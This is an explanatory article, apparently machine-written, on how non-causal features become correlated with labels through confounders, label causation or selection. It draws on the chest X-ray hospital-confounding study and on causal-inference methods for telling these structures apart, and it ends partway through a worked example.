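# Confounded and label-caused features: where non-causal correlations with a label come from, and what a learned model captures

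## How a feature can predict a label without causing it

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples to predict a label (Y), the recorded answer, from an input (X) such as an image or a document. Any property of the input that correlates with the label helps the prediction, whether or not it causes the label. Sometimes a third variable, called a confounder (U), causes both the property and the label. In other cases the label, or the state of the world that it records, causes the property, which is then called anti-causal. The two patterns can look identical in training data but behave differently when the conditions of data collection change.

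Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. The images also differed by site. For instance, technicians mark left and right with a metal token in the corner of the frame, and each site's tokens looked different. A neural network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. A token therefore predicts pneumonia without causing it, because it indicates which hospital the image came from.

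The core factor (S) is the one the model is meant to rely on to predict the label, here the disease in the patient's lungs. The non-causal factor (V) correlates with the label without causing it, here the look that a hospital gives its images. Both are latent factors, unrecorded properties of the world that help to produce the input. The confounder (U) is the hospital. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each image came from, but in most data sets the confounder is unrecorded.

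### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) define the arrow A → B to mean that setting A to different values while holding all else constant changes the probabilities of B. Leaving out the arrow is also an assumption, that A has no direct effect on B.

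A simple graph for the X-rays has five arrows. The hospital affects which patients arrive, and so how common the disease is (U → S). It also affects the look of the image (U → V). Disease and look together produce the image (S → X and V → X), and the disease leads to the label (S → Y). Each variable has a mechanism, meaning its probabilities given its direct causes, and the probability of the whole data set is the product of the mechanisms:

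P(U, S, V, X, Y) = P(U) · P(S | U) · P(V | U) · P(X | S, V) · P(Y | S)

An intervention replaces one of these mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows into the variable being set. The notation do(V = v) means that V is set to v rather than observed to be v. If NIH technicians switched to Mount Sinai's tokens, no patient's lungs would change, so P(Y | do(V = v)) = P(Y). But among images collected without this intervention, P(Y | V = v) still depends heavily on the token.

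### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases that share the same value of the third. The label Y is conditionally independent of the image's look V given the hospital U if P(Y | V, U) = P(Y | U), written Y ⊥ V | U. A graph shows which independences must hold. Correlation can pass along a path in either direction of the arrows, and three arrangements determine whether it does.

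| Arrangement | Example in the X-ray graph | Path open at first? | Path open once the middle variable is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | U → S → Y | Yes | No |
| Fork | V ← U → S | Yes | No |
| Collider | V → X ← S | No | Yes |

Knowing the value of a collider, a variable that two others both cause, opens the path between those causes. If an image is dark and only disease or an odd scanner setting could have darkened it, ruling out the scanner setting makes disease more likely, even if the two are unrelated in general. Knowing an effect of the collider also opens the path. By the rule called d-separation, two variables are independent if every path between them is closed at some point.

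Two paths join V to Y in the X-ray graph. The path V → X ← S → Y is closed at the collider X. The path V ← U → S → Y is open, so look and label correlate, but conditioning on U closes it. The results of Zech and colleagues fit this reading. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data scored 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking patients by their hospital's average rate of positive cases, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the mixed set.

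### The two structures

V and Y have a confounded relation, V ← U → Y, when U causes both of them, directly or through other variables, and neither V nor Y causes the other. V is label-caused, or anti-causal, when Y → V. Written as assignments, with N standing for independent random noise, the structures are:

- confounded: V := f(U, N₁) and Y := g(U, N₂)
- label-caused: Y := N₁ and V := f(Y, N₂)

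Both structures count as non-causal because forcing V has no effect on Y in either. Forcing Y changes V only in the label-caused structure, where P(V | do(Y = y)) = P(V | Y = y) as long as nothing else connects the two. In the confounded structure, P(V | do(Y = y)) = P(V). An espresso machine's pressure gauge, an example from *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), has the label-caused structure. Its reading predicts the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero does not change that pressure.

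Chest X-rays also contain label-caused features. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that such tubes appear in many of the NIH images labelled positive for the condition. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is easy to see, instead of the collapse, which may not be. Strictly, the condition leads to the tube and the label only records the condition, so the arrow Y → V treats the condition and its label as one thing. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, separate the two and draw the label as a possibly noisy copy of the condition, which makes the condition a common cause of the tube and the label. The choice between these diagrams matters less when the label follows the condition more closely.

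Observing V and Y alone cannot settle which structure is present. A label-caused process can produce any joint distribution of V and Y by drawing Y first and then V given Y. A confounded process can too, if U picks a pair of values and V and Y each take their value from that pair. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with storks and birth rates, which correlate across Europe. Babies might attract storks, storks might bring babies, or economic development might drive both, and all three graphs allow the same distributions of the two variables. Telling the structures apart requires something else, such as an intervention, further variables or knowledge of how people collected the data.

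The idea that a correlation needs a causal source goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. His common-cause principle holds that if two events are correlated, then one causes the other or an earlier common cause produces both. In the second case, the common cause "screens off" the events from each other, meaning that they are independent both when it is present and when it is absent. For example, a falling barometer precedes a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Philosophers dispute how widely the principle holds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists several proposed counterexamples, the best known from quantum mechanics. The rules for reading independence from a graph generalize Reichenbach's principle.

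*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced the terms causal and anti-causal learning. Its example of an anti-causal task is recognizing handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand, which produces the image. The core factor, the shape of the stroke, is therefore an effect of the label (Y → S), whereas in the X-ray graph the arrow runs from S to Y. The 2012 paper assumed no unobserved confounders. Later work, as Castro and colleagues observe, often handled confounded tasks much as if they were anti-causal, which blurs the distinction between the two structures.

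Selection can also create a correlation, and it falls outside Reichenbach's list because the correlation need not exist in the population. Suppose an archive keeps an X-ray if it came from a portable scanner or if it shows pneumonia, and that scanner type and pneumonia are unrelated among patients at large. Within the archive, every image from a fixed scanner shows pneumonia, so scanner type now predicts the label. Inclusion in the archive is a collider (V → inclusion ← Y), and anyone who studies the archive has already conditioned on it. Castro and colleagues distinguish this from selection on the image alone, which leaves P(Y | X) intact, and selection on the label alone, which leaves P(X | Y) intact. Only selection that depends on both, or on causes of both, creates a new association. Small samples can also produce accidental correlations, but those shrink as the sample grows.

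### Two routes from the confounder to the label

A confounder can affect the label indirectly or directly. In the indirect graph, V ← U → S → Y, the hospital affects how the image looks and how likely the patient is to have the disease. The disease alone determines the label, apart from noise. In the direct graph, V ← U → Y ← S, the hospital and the disease each affect the label. The hospital also affects how the image looks, but the disease is equally common in every hospital.

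The two graphs differ once we condition on the core factor S. In the indirect graph, S is the middle of a chain, so conditioning on it blocks the only open path between V and Y, and Y ⊥ V | S. Someone who knew the true state of the lungs would learn nothing more about the label from the token. In the direct graph, the path V ← U → Y does not pass through S and stays open. Even someone who knew the state of the lungs perfectly could guess the label better with the token, because it would indicate whose labelling habits had produced the label. Real images show S imperfectly, so the token helps a predictor in both graphs. Of two patients with the same ambiguous shadow, the one from the hospital where pneumonia is more common is more likely to have pneumonia.

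Jones and colleagues call the indirect case a prevalence disparity and the direct case an annotation disparity. As an example of an annotation disparity, they describe a language model that extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more errors in Spanish than in English. Scanners differ between the places where the two languages are used, so an image classifier can learn the link between scanner artefacts and label quality. When there is an annotation disparity, test labels produced by the same process contain the same kind of errors, and a model that reproduces those errors will score well. Jones and colleagues suggest that relabelling the data under one consistent policy may then be necessary.

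Both routes probably operated in the pneumonia data. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana images came from outpatients (U → S). The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports marked a case positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used (U → Y). Zech and colleagues thought either factor could produce large differences in prevalence, but they lacked the patient details to say how much each contributed.

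### Latent factors and learned representations

S and V are properties of the world that a model has no access to. It instead computes a representation h(X), a list of numbers on which it bases its prediction. Ordinary training does not make one of these numbers correspond to the disease and another to the scanner. Kaddour and colleagues describe learned dimensions as often entangled, meaning that a single number mixes several factors.

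The representation is a function of the image, and the image is an effect of V, so h(X) sits at the end of any path that runs through V. In the confounded case the path is h(X) ← X ← V ← U → Y, and in the label-caused case it is h(X) ← X ← V ← Y. Either way a correlation between V and the label passes on to the representation. A simple coordinate h₁ = aS + bV shows how the parts combine:

Cov(h₁, Y) = a · Cov(S, Y) + b · Cov(V, Y)

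You cannot tell from the total how much each term contributes, or which structure produces the second. When Zech and colleagues examined a network's internal features, the hospital accounted for more of the main variation than pneumonia did. Covering the metal token would not have removed the information about the hospital, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

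### Ordinary training, environments and distribution shift

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n examples, it searches for the model f with the smallest average error,

R(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far each prediction falls from its label. The formula pools all the examples and contains no term for where a correlation came from. If V is easier to extract from the input than S and correlates strongly with the label, a model trained this way will tend to rely on V, according to Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

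An environment (E) is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a website. In the X-ray case, the hospital is the confounder, and it is also the environment because someone recorded it. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. On a causal graph, an arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism changes between environments, while the mechanisms of variables without such an arrow stay the same. Some training methods use data from several environments. For example, invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn a representation for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

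Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, deliberately varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the same-hospital score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set held only 39 positive cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be noise.

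The two structures respond differently to such changes. In the confounded case, suppose pneumonia has a prevalence of 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH. If each hospital supplies half the images, 90% of the pneumonia cases have the Mount Sinai look. If Mount Sinai supplies only a tenth, the figure falls to 50%, even though neither hospital has changed its practices, because P(V | Y) depends on the mix of hospitals. By contrast, if 60% of patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube when the image is taken, that figure stays at 60% whether the condition affects one patient in ten or one in a hundred. This second kind of change is label shift: the labels become more or less common, but the way each label produces features stays the same. Anyone who knows the new label frequencies can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The correction fails if the mechanism itself changes. In an emergency department,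 patients with a collapsed lung arrive before anyone has inserted a tube, so a model that relies on tubes would miss them.

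## Working out which structure a data set has

Consider a data set with two yes-or-no variables, a label Y and a feature V. Suppose that the label causes the feature: a fair coin sets Y, and V copies Y 90% of the time. Now suppose instead that a confounder causes both. A fair coin sets U, and Y and V each copy U with probability q, independently of each other. Y and V agree when both copies succeed or both fail, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.9 when q is about 0.947, and both processes then produce the same table:

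| | V = 0 | V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A larger sample would only make the estimates of these four numbers more precise. It cannot distinguish between explanations that generate the same distribution, as Ni (2026) observes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of methods for learning causal graphs from data.

The two processes respond differently when the shares of cases with Y = 1 or U = 1 change. In the label-caused process, if the share with Y = 1 rises to 90%, V still copies Y 90% of the time, so P(V = 1 | Y = 0) stays at 0.10. In the confounded process, suppose the share with U = 1 rises to 90%. Y = 0 and V = 1 occur together when one copy fails and the other succeeds, which has probability q(1 − q) = 0.05 whatever the value of U. But P(Y = 0) falls from 0.5 to about 0.142, so P(V = 1 | Y = 0) rises to 0.05 / 0.142,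 or about 0.35. It rises because about a third of the cases with Y = 0 are now failed copies of U = 1, and V is usually 1 in those cases.

Setting a variable by hand also separates the processes, but only if that variable is Y. The last three rows of this table use the original fair coins.

| Quantity | Label-caused | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Share with V = 1 among cases with Y = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
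| The same share after the change of mix | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Share with V = 1 after setting Y to 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share with V = 1 after setting Y to 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share with Y = 1 after setting V to either value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Four checks on a real data set

Nobody knows the causal graph of a real data set in advance, so evidence about it has to come from outside the data. The easiest source is the history of the label: who or what produced it, when, and from what information. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives the rule of thumb for language data that the variable that exists first is typically the cause, as long as the later one was a response to it and not to some common source. Under this rule, the same task can have different causal directions in different data sets. For the question-answering data set SQuAD, annotators started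 from a piece of text and wrote a question that it answers. The answer therefore causes the question, and a model that answers questions predicts a cause from its effect. For Natural Questions, search queries came first and the answers followed, so the model predicts an effect from its cause.

The rule also works for single features. A technician places the metal token before a radiologist reads the X-ray, so the label cannot have caused the token. This order alone does not establish a confounder, because the token could in principle influence the radiologist, or selection could have created the correlation.

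The second check is to imagine changing only the recorded label, as a clerical error would, and ask whether V would change. If it would not, the record does not cause V, but the true state behind the record still might. For example, a clerical error would not remove a chest tube, but a patient whose lung had never collapsed would not have received one. It therefore helps to imagine changing the true state too. A patient at Mount Sinai without pneumonia would still have had the hospital's token in the frame, which suggests that the token correlates with the label because of a confounder rather than the disease.

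If data from several environments are available, comparing P(V | Y) between them can help identify the structure. The data fit the label-caused structure if P(V | Y) stays the same as labels become more or less common, and the confounded one if it changes with the mix of cases. Neither result is proof. For example, if the collectors of the confounded data above randomly discard cases with Y = 0 until 90% of the remainder have Y = 1, P(V | Y) doesn't change, so P(V = 1 | Y = 0) is still 0.10 even though the relation is confounded.

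The opposite mistake is possible with Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits that researchers use to test training methods. Each digit's label determines its colour, with some exceptions, so the colour is label-caused. But the rate of exceptions differs between environments, so P(V | Y) varies. Someone who compared the environments without knowing this would wrongly infer a hidden confounder.

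Any reading of such a comparison depends on an assumption about what changed. BACKSHIFT, a method from 2015 that Ni reviews, states the assumption explicitly for linear systems. The environments may add independent variation to the variables, but the effects of the variables on each other must stay fixed, and so must any confounding. Say that V = bY + noise, where the noise may share a confounder with Y, and that one environment adds variation of size d to Y. Then:

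- Var(Y) rises by d
- Cov(V, Y) rises by b · d

Dividing the second change by the first gives b. The confounder contributes the same amount to the covariance in both environments, so subtracting one covariance from the other cancels it. In the purely confounded structure, b is zero and the covariance does not change. But if the environments also differ in the confounder, as hospitals differ in their mix of patients, the covariance changes anyway and b appears to be non-zero.

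Two other proposals also use data from several environments. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) needs only observational data. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) also measures how strong the confounding is, but assumes that we know which mechanisms changed between environments.

If the data set records a suspected confounder U, a more direct test is to check whether the feature V and the label Y still correlate among cases with the same U. If the correlation vanishes, U may be a common cause of both or a step between the label and the feature (Y → U → V), so we still need to know whether U came before or after Y. If the data contain only a rough proxy for U, some correlation will remain even when confounding explains all of it.

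The last check is to use any intervention whose target is known. In the worked example, P(V = 1) differs by 0.8 between cases with Y = 1 and cases with Y = 0. If setting Y by hand produces the whole difference, the relation is label-caused. If it produces none of it, the relation is confounded, and if it produces part of it, the relation may be both. Setting V by hand can only show whether V is a non-causal factor, not which kind. If Y is a disease, the nearest practical equivalent of setting Y is a randomized trial of a preventive treatment, which could show whether V becomes rarer along with the disease. The treatment must not affect V by some other route. Ni adds that when an intervention's target is unknown, further assumptions are needed to tell a changed mechanism from a change in selection or confounding.

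### The direction of human labelling

How a label came about is hardest to interpret when people label images, and researchers disagree about the direction of causation. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three views of digit recognition, in which the label causes the image, the image causes the label, or hidden variables cause both.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, argue that the label is an effect of the object's properties. They imagine a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it. Distracting the photographer may make the label wrong but doesn't change the image. Breaking part of the camera's sensor changes the image but not the label. So neither the image nor the label causes the other, and properties of the scene cause both. If the object had a different shape, the photographer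 would label it differently, but a wrong label wouldn't change the object's shape. The arrow therefore runs from the core factor to the label (S → Y), and they build their generative model on that graph.

They also object to earlier models in which the label causes the core factor. If the label is a noisy record, such a model implies that adding errors to a data set's labels would change the objects in its pictures. In the handwriting example of Schölkopf and colleagues, by contrast, the intention to write a 7 causes the image.

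Much of this dispute arises because the two sides use "label" for different variables. In the handwriting example, the label is the writer's intention, which exists before the image. Liu and colleagues use the word for an entry in a data set. A single graph can contain both variables. The intention causes the shape, the shape causes the image, and the recorded label is either a copy of the intention or someone's later reading of the shape. Of the two, only the intention would change the image if altered.

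The distinction matters in practice even when records are fairly accurate. Suppose U in the worked example's confounded process is the true state, and Y is a record of it that is right 94.7% of the time. V is then an effect of the true state, though many people would call it label-caused. When the state becomes more common, P(V = 1 | Y = 0) rises from 0.10 to 0.35, because a larger share of the negative records are mistakes. A correction for label shift that treated the record as the state would therefore be wrong.

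Even once the record is separated from the state, the causal direction can depend on who assigns the label. The broken-sensor argument works for a photographer who sees the scene, but an annotator who sees only the image might well give a different label if the sensor were damaged. For that annotator, the image does cause the recorded label. Intent classification, where a model predicts what the writer of a text wanted, can have either direction for the same reason. Jin and colleagues classify it as anti-causal if the writers disclose their intent before writing, and as causal if other people read the text and annotate it.

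Annotators who work from the image can also respond to the non-causal factor. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, point out that people may use background colour as a clue when a digit is too blurry to read. The colour then helps cause the recorded label, although it has no effect on which digit the writer meant. Whether V counts as non-causal therefore depends on whether the model is meant to predict the recorded label or the underlying state.

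### The claim that a common cause is always present

Drawing on earlier work on causal inference, Qin and colleagues also state more generally that a spurious correlation between a feature and a label represents a latent common cause. They illustrate this with a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. The latent variable here has four values, one for each combination of digit and colour.

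Anyone can invent a U of this kind for any table, but it need not exist. In the label-caused process at the start of this section, setting Y by hand changes V, whereas if an invented U determined both Y and V, setting Y would leave V unchanged. The paper itself accepts that the label may cause the colour in Colored MNIST, if someone assigns the colours by digit. The proposition therefore holds only once other evidence has ruled out a direct effect and selection.

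Qin and colleagues themselves go on to doubt the proposition, for a different reason. A network trained on digits with the 90% colour pattern did badly on digits without it, although accuracy exceeded 95% when the training and test sets followed the same pattern. They reason that a common cause of colour and label would leave the relation between shape and label undistorted, so the network should have handled digits without the pattern. They propose instead that training conditions on the representation the network learns, which is a common effect of colour and label.

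The drop in accuracy in the experiment is evidence that the network relied on colour, but not of why colour correlated with the label. With ordinary training, a network can learn to rely on a predictive colour whatever the source of the correlation.

### Statistical tests for a hidden common cause

Some methods for choosing between structures use only the observed distribution. They need an extra assumption, usually that the true explanation is in some sense the simplest.

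Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery*, ask whether there is a simple variable U that makes V and Y conditionally independent. Without the word "simple" the question is trivial, because U = Y always works. They first measure simplicity by the number of values a variable can take. Suppose that V has m possible values, Y has n and U has k. If U is the only link between V and Y, then

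P(V = v, Y = y) = Σᵤ P(U = u) · P(V = v | U = u) · P(Y = y | U = u)

The m-by-n table is then a sum of k tables, each of whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Its rank, the largest number of rows none of which is a combination of the others, is therefore at most k. With three scanner types, three diagnoses and a two-valued confounder, the table's determinant would be exactly zero. A direct effect between V and Y almost always makes the determinant non-zero.

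The theorem covers the case where k is smaller than both m and n. It compares pure confounding with a graph that has both the confounder and a direct arrow. If the probabilities in the second graph are drawn at random, then with probability 1 no k-valued variable alone can account for the resulting table. So if a k-valued U can account for the observed table, the method infers that there is no direct arrow.

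The theorem does not help with two binary variables, because k would have to be 1 and a variable with one value cannot explain any correlation. Ni similarly warns that several other restrictions that help with more categories are uninformative for binary data. Real mechanisms may also not resemble random draws. Suppose a diagnosis has five grades of severity, doctors use one of five devices, and the choice depends only on whether the case is severe. The table then has rank 2 with no confounder. The "simple variable" is whether severity is above a threshold, which is a step between the label and the feature. Kocaoglu and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in an older technique, probabilistic latent semantic analysis, which fits a chain and a fork equally well. The theorem also assumes the exact probabilities are known, but in a finite sample the determinant would hardly ever be exactly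 zero.

A second version of the method measures simplicity by Shannon entropy, the average information in a variable. This allows U to have many values if most of them are rare. The algorithm looks for the U that minimizes

I(V; Y | U) + β · H(U),

where I(V; Y | U) is the dependence left between V and Y once U is known, H(U) is the entropy of U, and β sets the trade-off between them. Kocaoglu and colleagues only conjecture that this version identifies the right graph, though in their simulations it did so with probability close to 1. The user also has to choose a threshold for what counts as low entropy. In the worked example U carries one bit of information, the same as Y, so it would not count as simple.

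Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Don’t Confound Yourself*, compares how concisely two models describe the data. In the causal model, independent features jointly determine Y through a linear regression. In the confounded model, a few latent factors produce the features and Y alike. For each model, the method computes a code length,

L = −log ∫ P(data | θ) · P(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the model's parameters, and it chooses the model with the shorter code. Kaltenpoth proves that with unlimited data the choice is correct, provided that one of the two models generated the data and there are fewer latent factors than features.

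The method works much better with many features than with one. On simulated data with three latent factors, it was almost always right with nine features. With one feature, it beat chance only on the 75% of data sets where it was most confident. It also did well in a physical experiment where the features were the pixels of a nine-pixel image on a screen and the target was the brightness at a light sensor. Two small lamps driven by the same random signal acted as the confounder, and the method's confidence changed almost linearly with the strength of the confounding. But on 47 real pairs of single variables, it leaned towards "causal" even for pairs that Kaltenpoth judged to be mainly confounded.

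This test doesn't quite fit non-causal factors, because its causal model has arrows from the features to the label, and a non-causal factor does not cause the label. When a label causes several features, the label is their common source, so the confounded model would also describe them well. A "confounded" result therefore does not rule out the label-caused structure.

Researchers can also use description length to infer causal direction. This relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process producing a cause and the process turning it into an effect contain no information about each other. If so, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than the reverse order. Jin and colleagues tested this on six sets of translated sentences for which they knew the original language. Describing the original first took fewer bits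 in five of them. For English translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 thousand bits, compared with 2,427 thousand in reverse. The exception was French translated into English, which took 759 thousand bits with the original first and 703 thousand in reverse. They suggest that the small data set or confounding through shared grammar and meaning could explain this exception. They knew of no reliable way to test the differences for statistical significance.

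*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) trained a model on examples of cause and effect to recognize causal direction from data. It then applied the model to image collections and linked anti-causal features to the objects themselves. This suggests that the core factor in such images is often an effect of the label, but the method does not test for hidden confounders.

### Unlabelled data as a clue

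The principle of independent mechanisms also predicts when semi-supervised learning can help. In this method, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, which provide more information about P(X), the distribution of inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that if the input causes the label, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the unlabelled examples should not help. If the label causes the input, P(X) and P(Y | X) are linked, so the unlabelled examples may help.

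Suppose a disease raises a blood measurement from around 0 to around 10. Unlabelled measurements will form two clusters, the boundary belongs in the gap between them, and a few labels are enough to identify which cluster is which. Now suppose the measurement determines the label instead, through a hospital rule that every patient above 7 gets treatment. There is no reason to expect a gap in the measurements at 7, so unlabelled data will not help find the threshold.

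Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction by re-analysing published results. Before looking at the outcomes, they judged seven of the regression data sets to be anti-causal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anti-causal sets, with a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest that their two-sided test can give for seven cases. The p-value for the causal sets was 0.6523. Classification provided less evidence, because only three of the 26 data sets in the larger comparison counted as causal.

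Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise for language tasks with a larger sample. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 1.70 percentage points across 50 anti-causal results and 0.04 across 55 causal ones (p = 0.011). They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction by enciphering English sentences, shifting each letter 13 places, and adding noise to whichever text was to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised the score for recovering the cause by 38 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, and the score for predicting the effect by 2 to 4 points. Part of this gap may arise because the method trained the model to reconstruct clean text from corrupted text, which is also what recovering the cause required.

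The gain from unlabelled data is weak evidence of which structure a single data set has. In the language survey, the gains on causal tasks had a standard deviation of 4.23 points. If those gains were normally distributed, about a third of causal tasks would gain more than the anti-causal average. Jin and colleagues also warn that published results may be a biased selection.

A more basic problem is that Schölkopf and colleagues put anti-causal and confounded classification data sets in one category, because their argument allows unlabelled data to help in both. A gain from unlabelled data is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that the input simply causes the label, but not evidence for a label-caused feature over a confounded one.

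The gain also reflects the input as a whole, which may contain both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) finds that, in this mixed case, the useful information is in the distribution of the effect features given the cause features. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to more flexible graphs. The method fits a causal model to labelled and unlabelled data, then trains the predictor on synthetic labelled examples generated from that model. The unlabelled data are useful here because the graph is known, so the method is not an easy way to discover whether a particular V is confounded.

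### Why domain knowledge is needed

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show how little we can infer about a correlation's source from the correlation alone. The paper responds to a proposal that every correlation between a single word and a label should count as spurious, since context can always change what a word contributes. Each sentence in the grammar has a subject, a linking phrase and a description, as in "the pizza / was not / too greasy". The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the linking phrase and the description.

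The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how they go together:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.8, then 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged. The correlation is confounded because the grammar's initial choice affects both the food and the sentiment.

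The grammar then expresses the sentiment either directly ("was delicious") or through negation ("was not disappointing"). If it expresses each sentiment directly 90% of the time, 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive. The adjective now predicts the label exactly as well as the word "pizza" does, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. Word counts alone would give no reason to treat the adjective and "pizza" differently.

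A causal feature can also be uncorrelated with the label. If the grammar uses negation half the time for both sentiments, a favourable adjective appears equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither the adjective nor the negation then predicts the label by itself, although changing either one would reverse the label. Removing every feature that correlates with the label would discard causes, and the remaining features would not necessarily be harmless.

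Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition of a spurious correlation is possible without knowledge of the domain. The toy grammar treats the text as the cause of the label, but Eisenstein acknowledges that this choice is disputable, since a writer may have the sentiment in mind before writing. No one can write down a complete causal model of a language, but a partial one is often enough to identify changes that should not affect a label. For instance, the sentiment of a film review should not change if different actors had given the same performances, even though some actors appear mostly in well-liked films.

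## What ordinary training learns from each structure

Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes average error, so it cannot distinguish causal signals from non-causal ones, as *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) observes. A common error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, log loss is lowest when the model outputs P(Y | X), the true probability of each label given the input.

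That ideal model uses a non-causal factor V only if V still carries information about the label Y once the core factor S is known. If Y ⊥ V | S, V adds nothing to a model that measures S perfectly. Otherwise, a model that ignores V makes larger errors than one that uses it.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses this criterion to define a spurious feature as one that, during training, adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none in deployment. This definition is narrower than common usage, because trained networks also rely on features that add nothing to what the core feature provides.

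### Three worked examples

S, V and Y are yes-or-no variables here, each with both values equally common. We measure evidence in log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), because the contributions of S and V then add together.

In the structure S → Y → V, V is a label-caused feature. If S agrees with Y 75% of the time and V agrees with Y 90% of the time, the weight on S is ln(0.75 / 0.25), about 1.10, and the weight on V is ln(0.90 / 0.10), about 2.20. V outweighs S when the two disagree, so the model's prediction always matches V. The model is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that uses S alone. If V's agreement with the label later falls to 10%, the model's accuracy also falls to 10%.

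Now suppose that a confounder U links V to S, and the label depends on S alone (V ← U → S → Y). Y equals S 75% of the time, and V equals S 90% of the time. V by itself predicts Y fairly well, matching it with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. But Y ⊥ V | S, so a model that reads S perfectly gives V a weight of zero, and its accuracy stays at 75% whatever happens to V.

The result changes if the model reads S correctly only 80% of the time. When its reading conflicts with V, the odds that V, rather than the reading, matches S are (0.9 × 0.2) to (0.1 × 0.8), or 9 to 4. The label then matches V with probability (9 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25) / 13, or about 0.60, so the model again follows V. The weights are about 0.71 on V and 0.32 on the reading of S. Accuracy is 70%, but it falls to 30% if V later equals S only 10% of the time. If the model reads S correctly 95% of the time, its predictions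 follow S instead, and its accuracy is 72.5% both before and after this reversal. V still affects the model's confidence unless the reading is perfect.

In the last example, the confounder acts on the label directly (V ← U → Y ← S), as when hospitals label the same disease differently. S and U are independent, and V equals U 95% of the time. The third column of this table shows how the label depends on S and U. The fourth gives the probabilities available to a model that sees V instead of U. Its first entry, for example, is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87.

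| S | U (third column) or V (fourth column) | P(Y = 1 given S and U) | P(Y = 1 given S and V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

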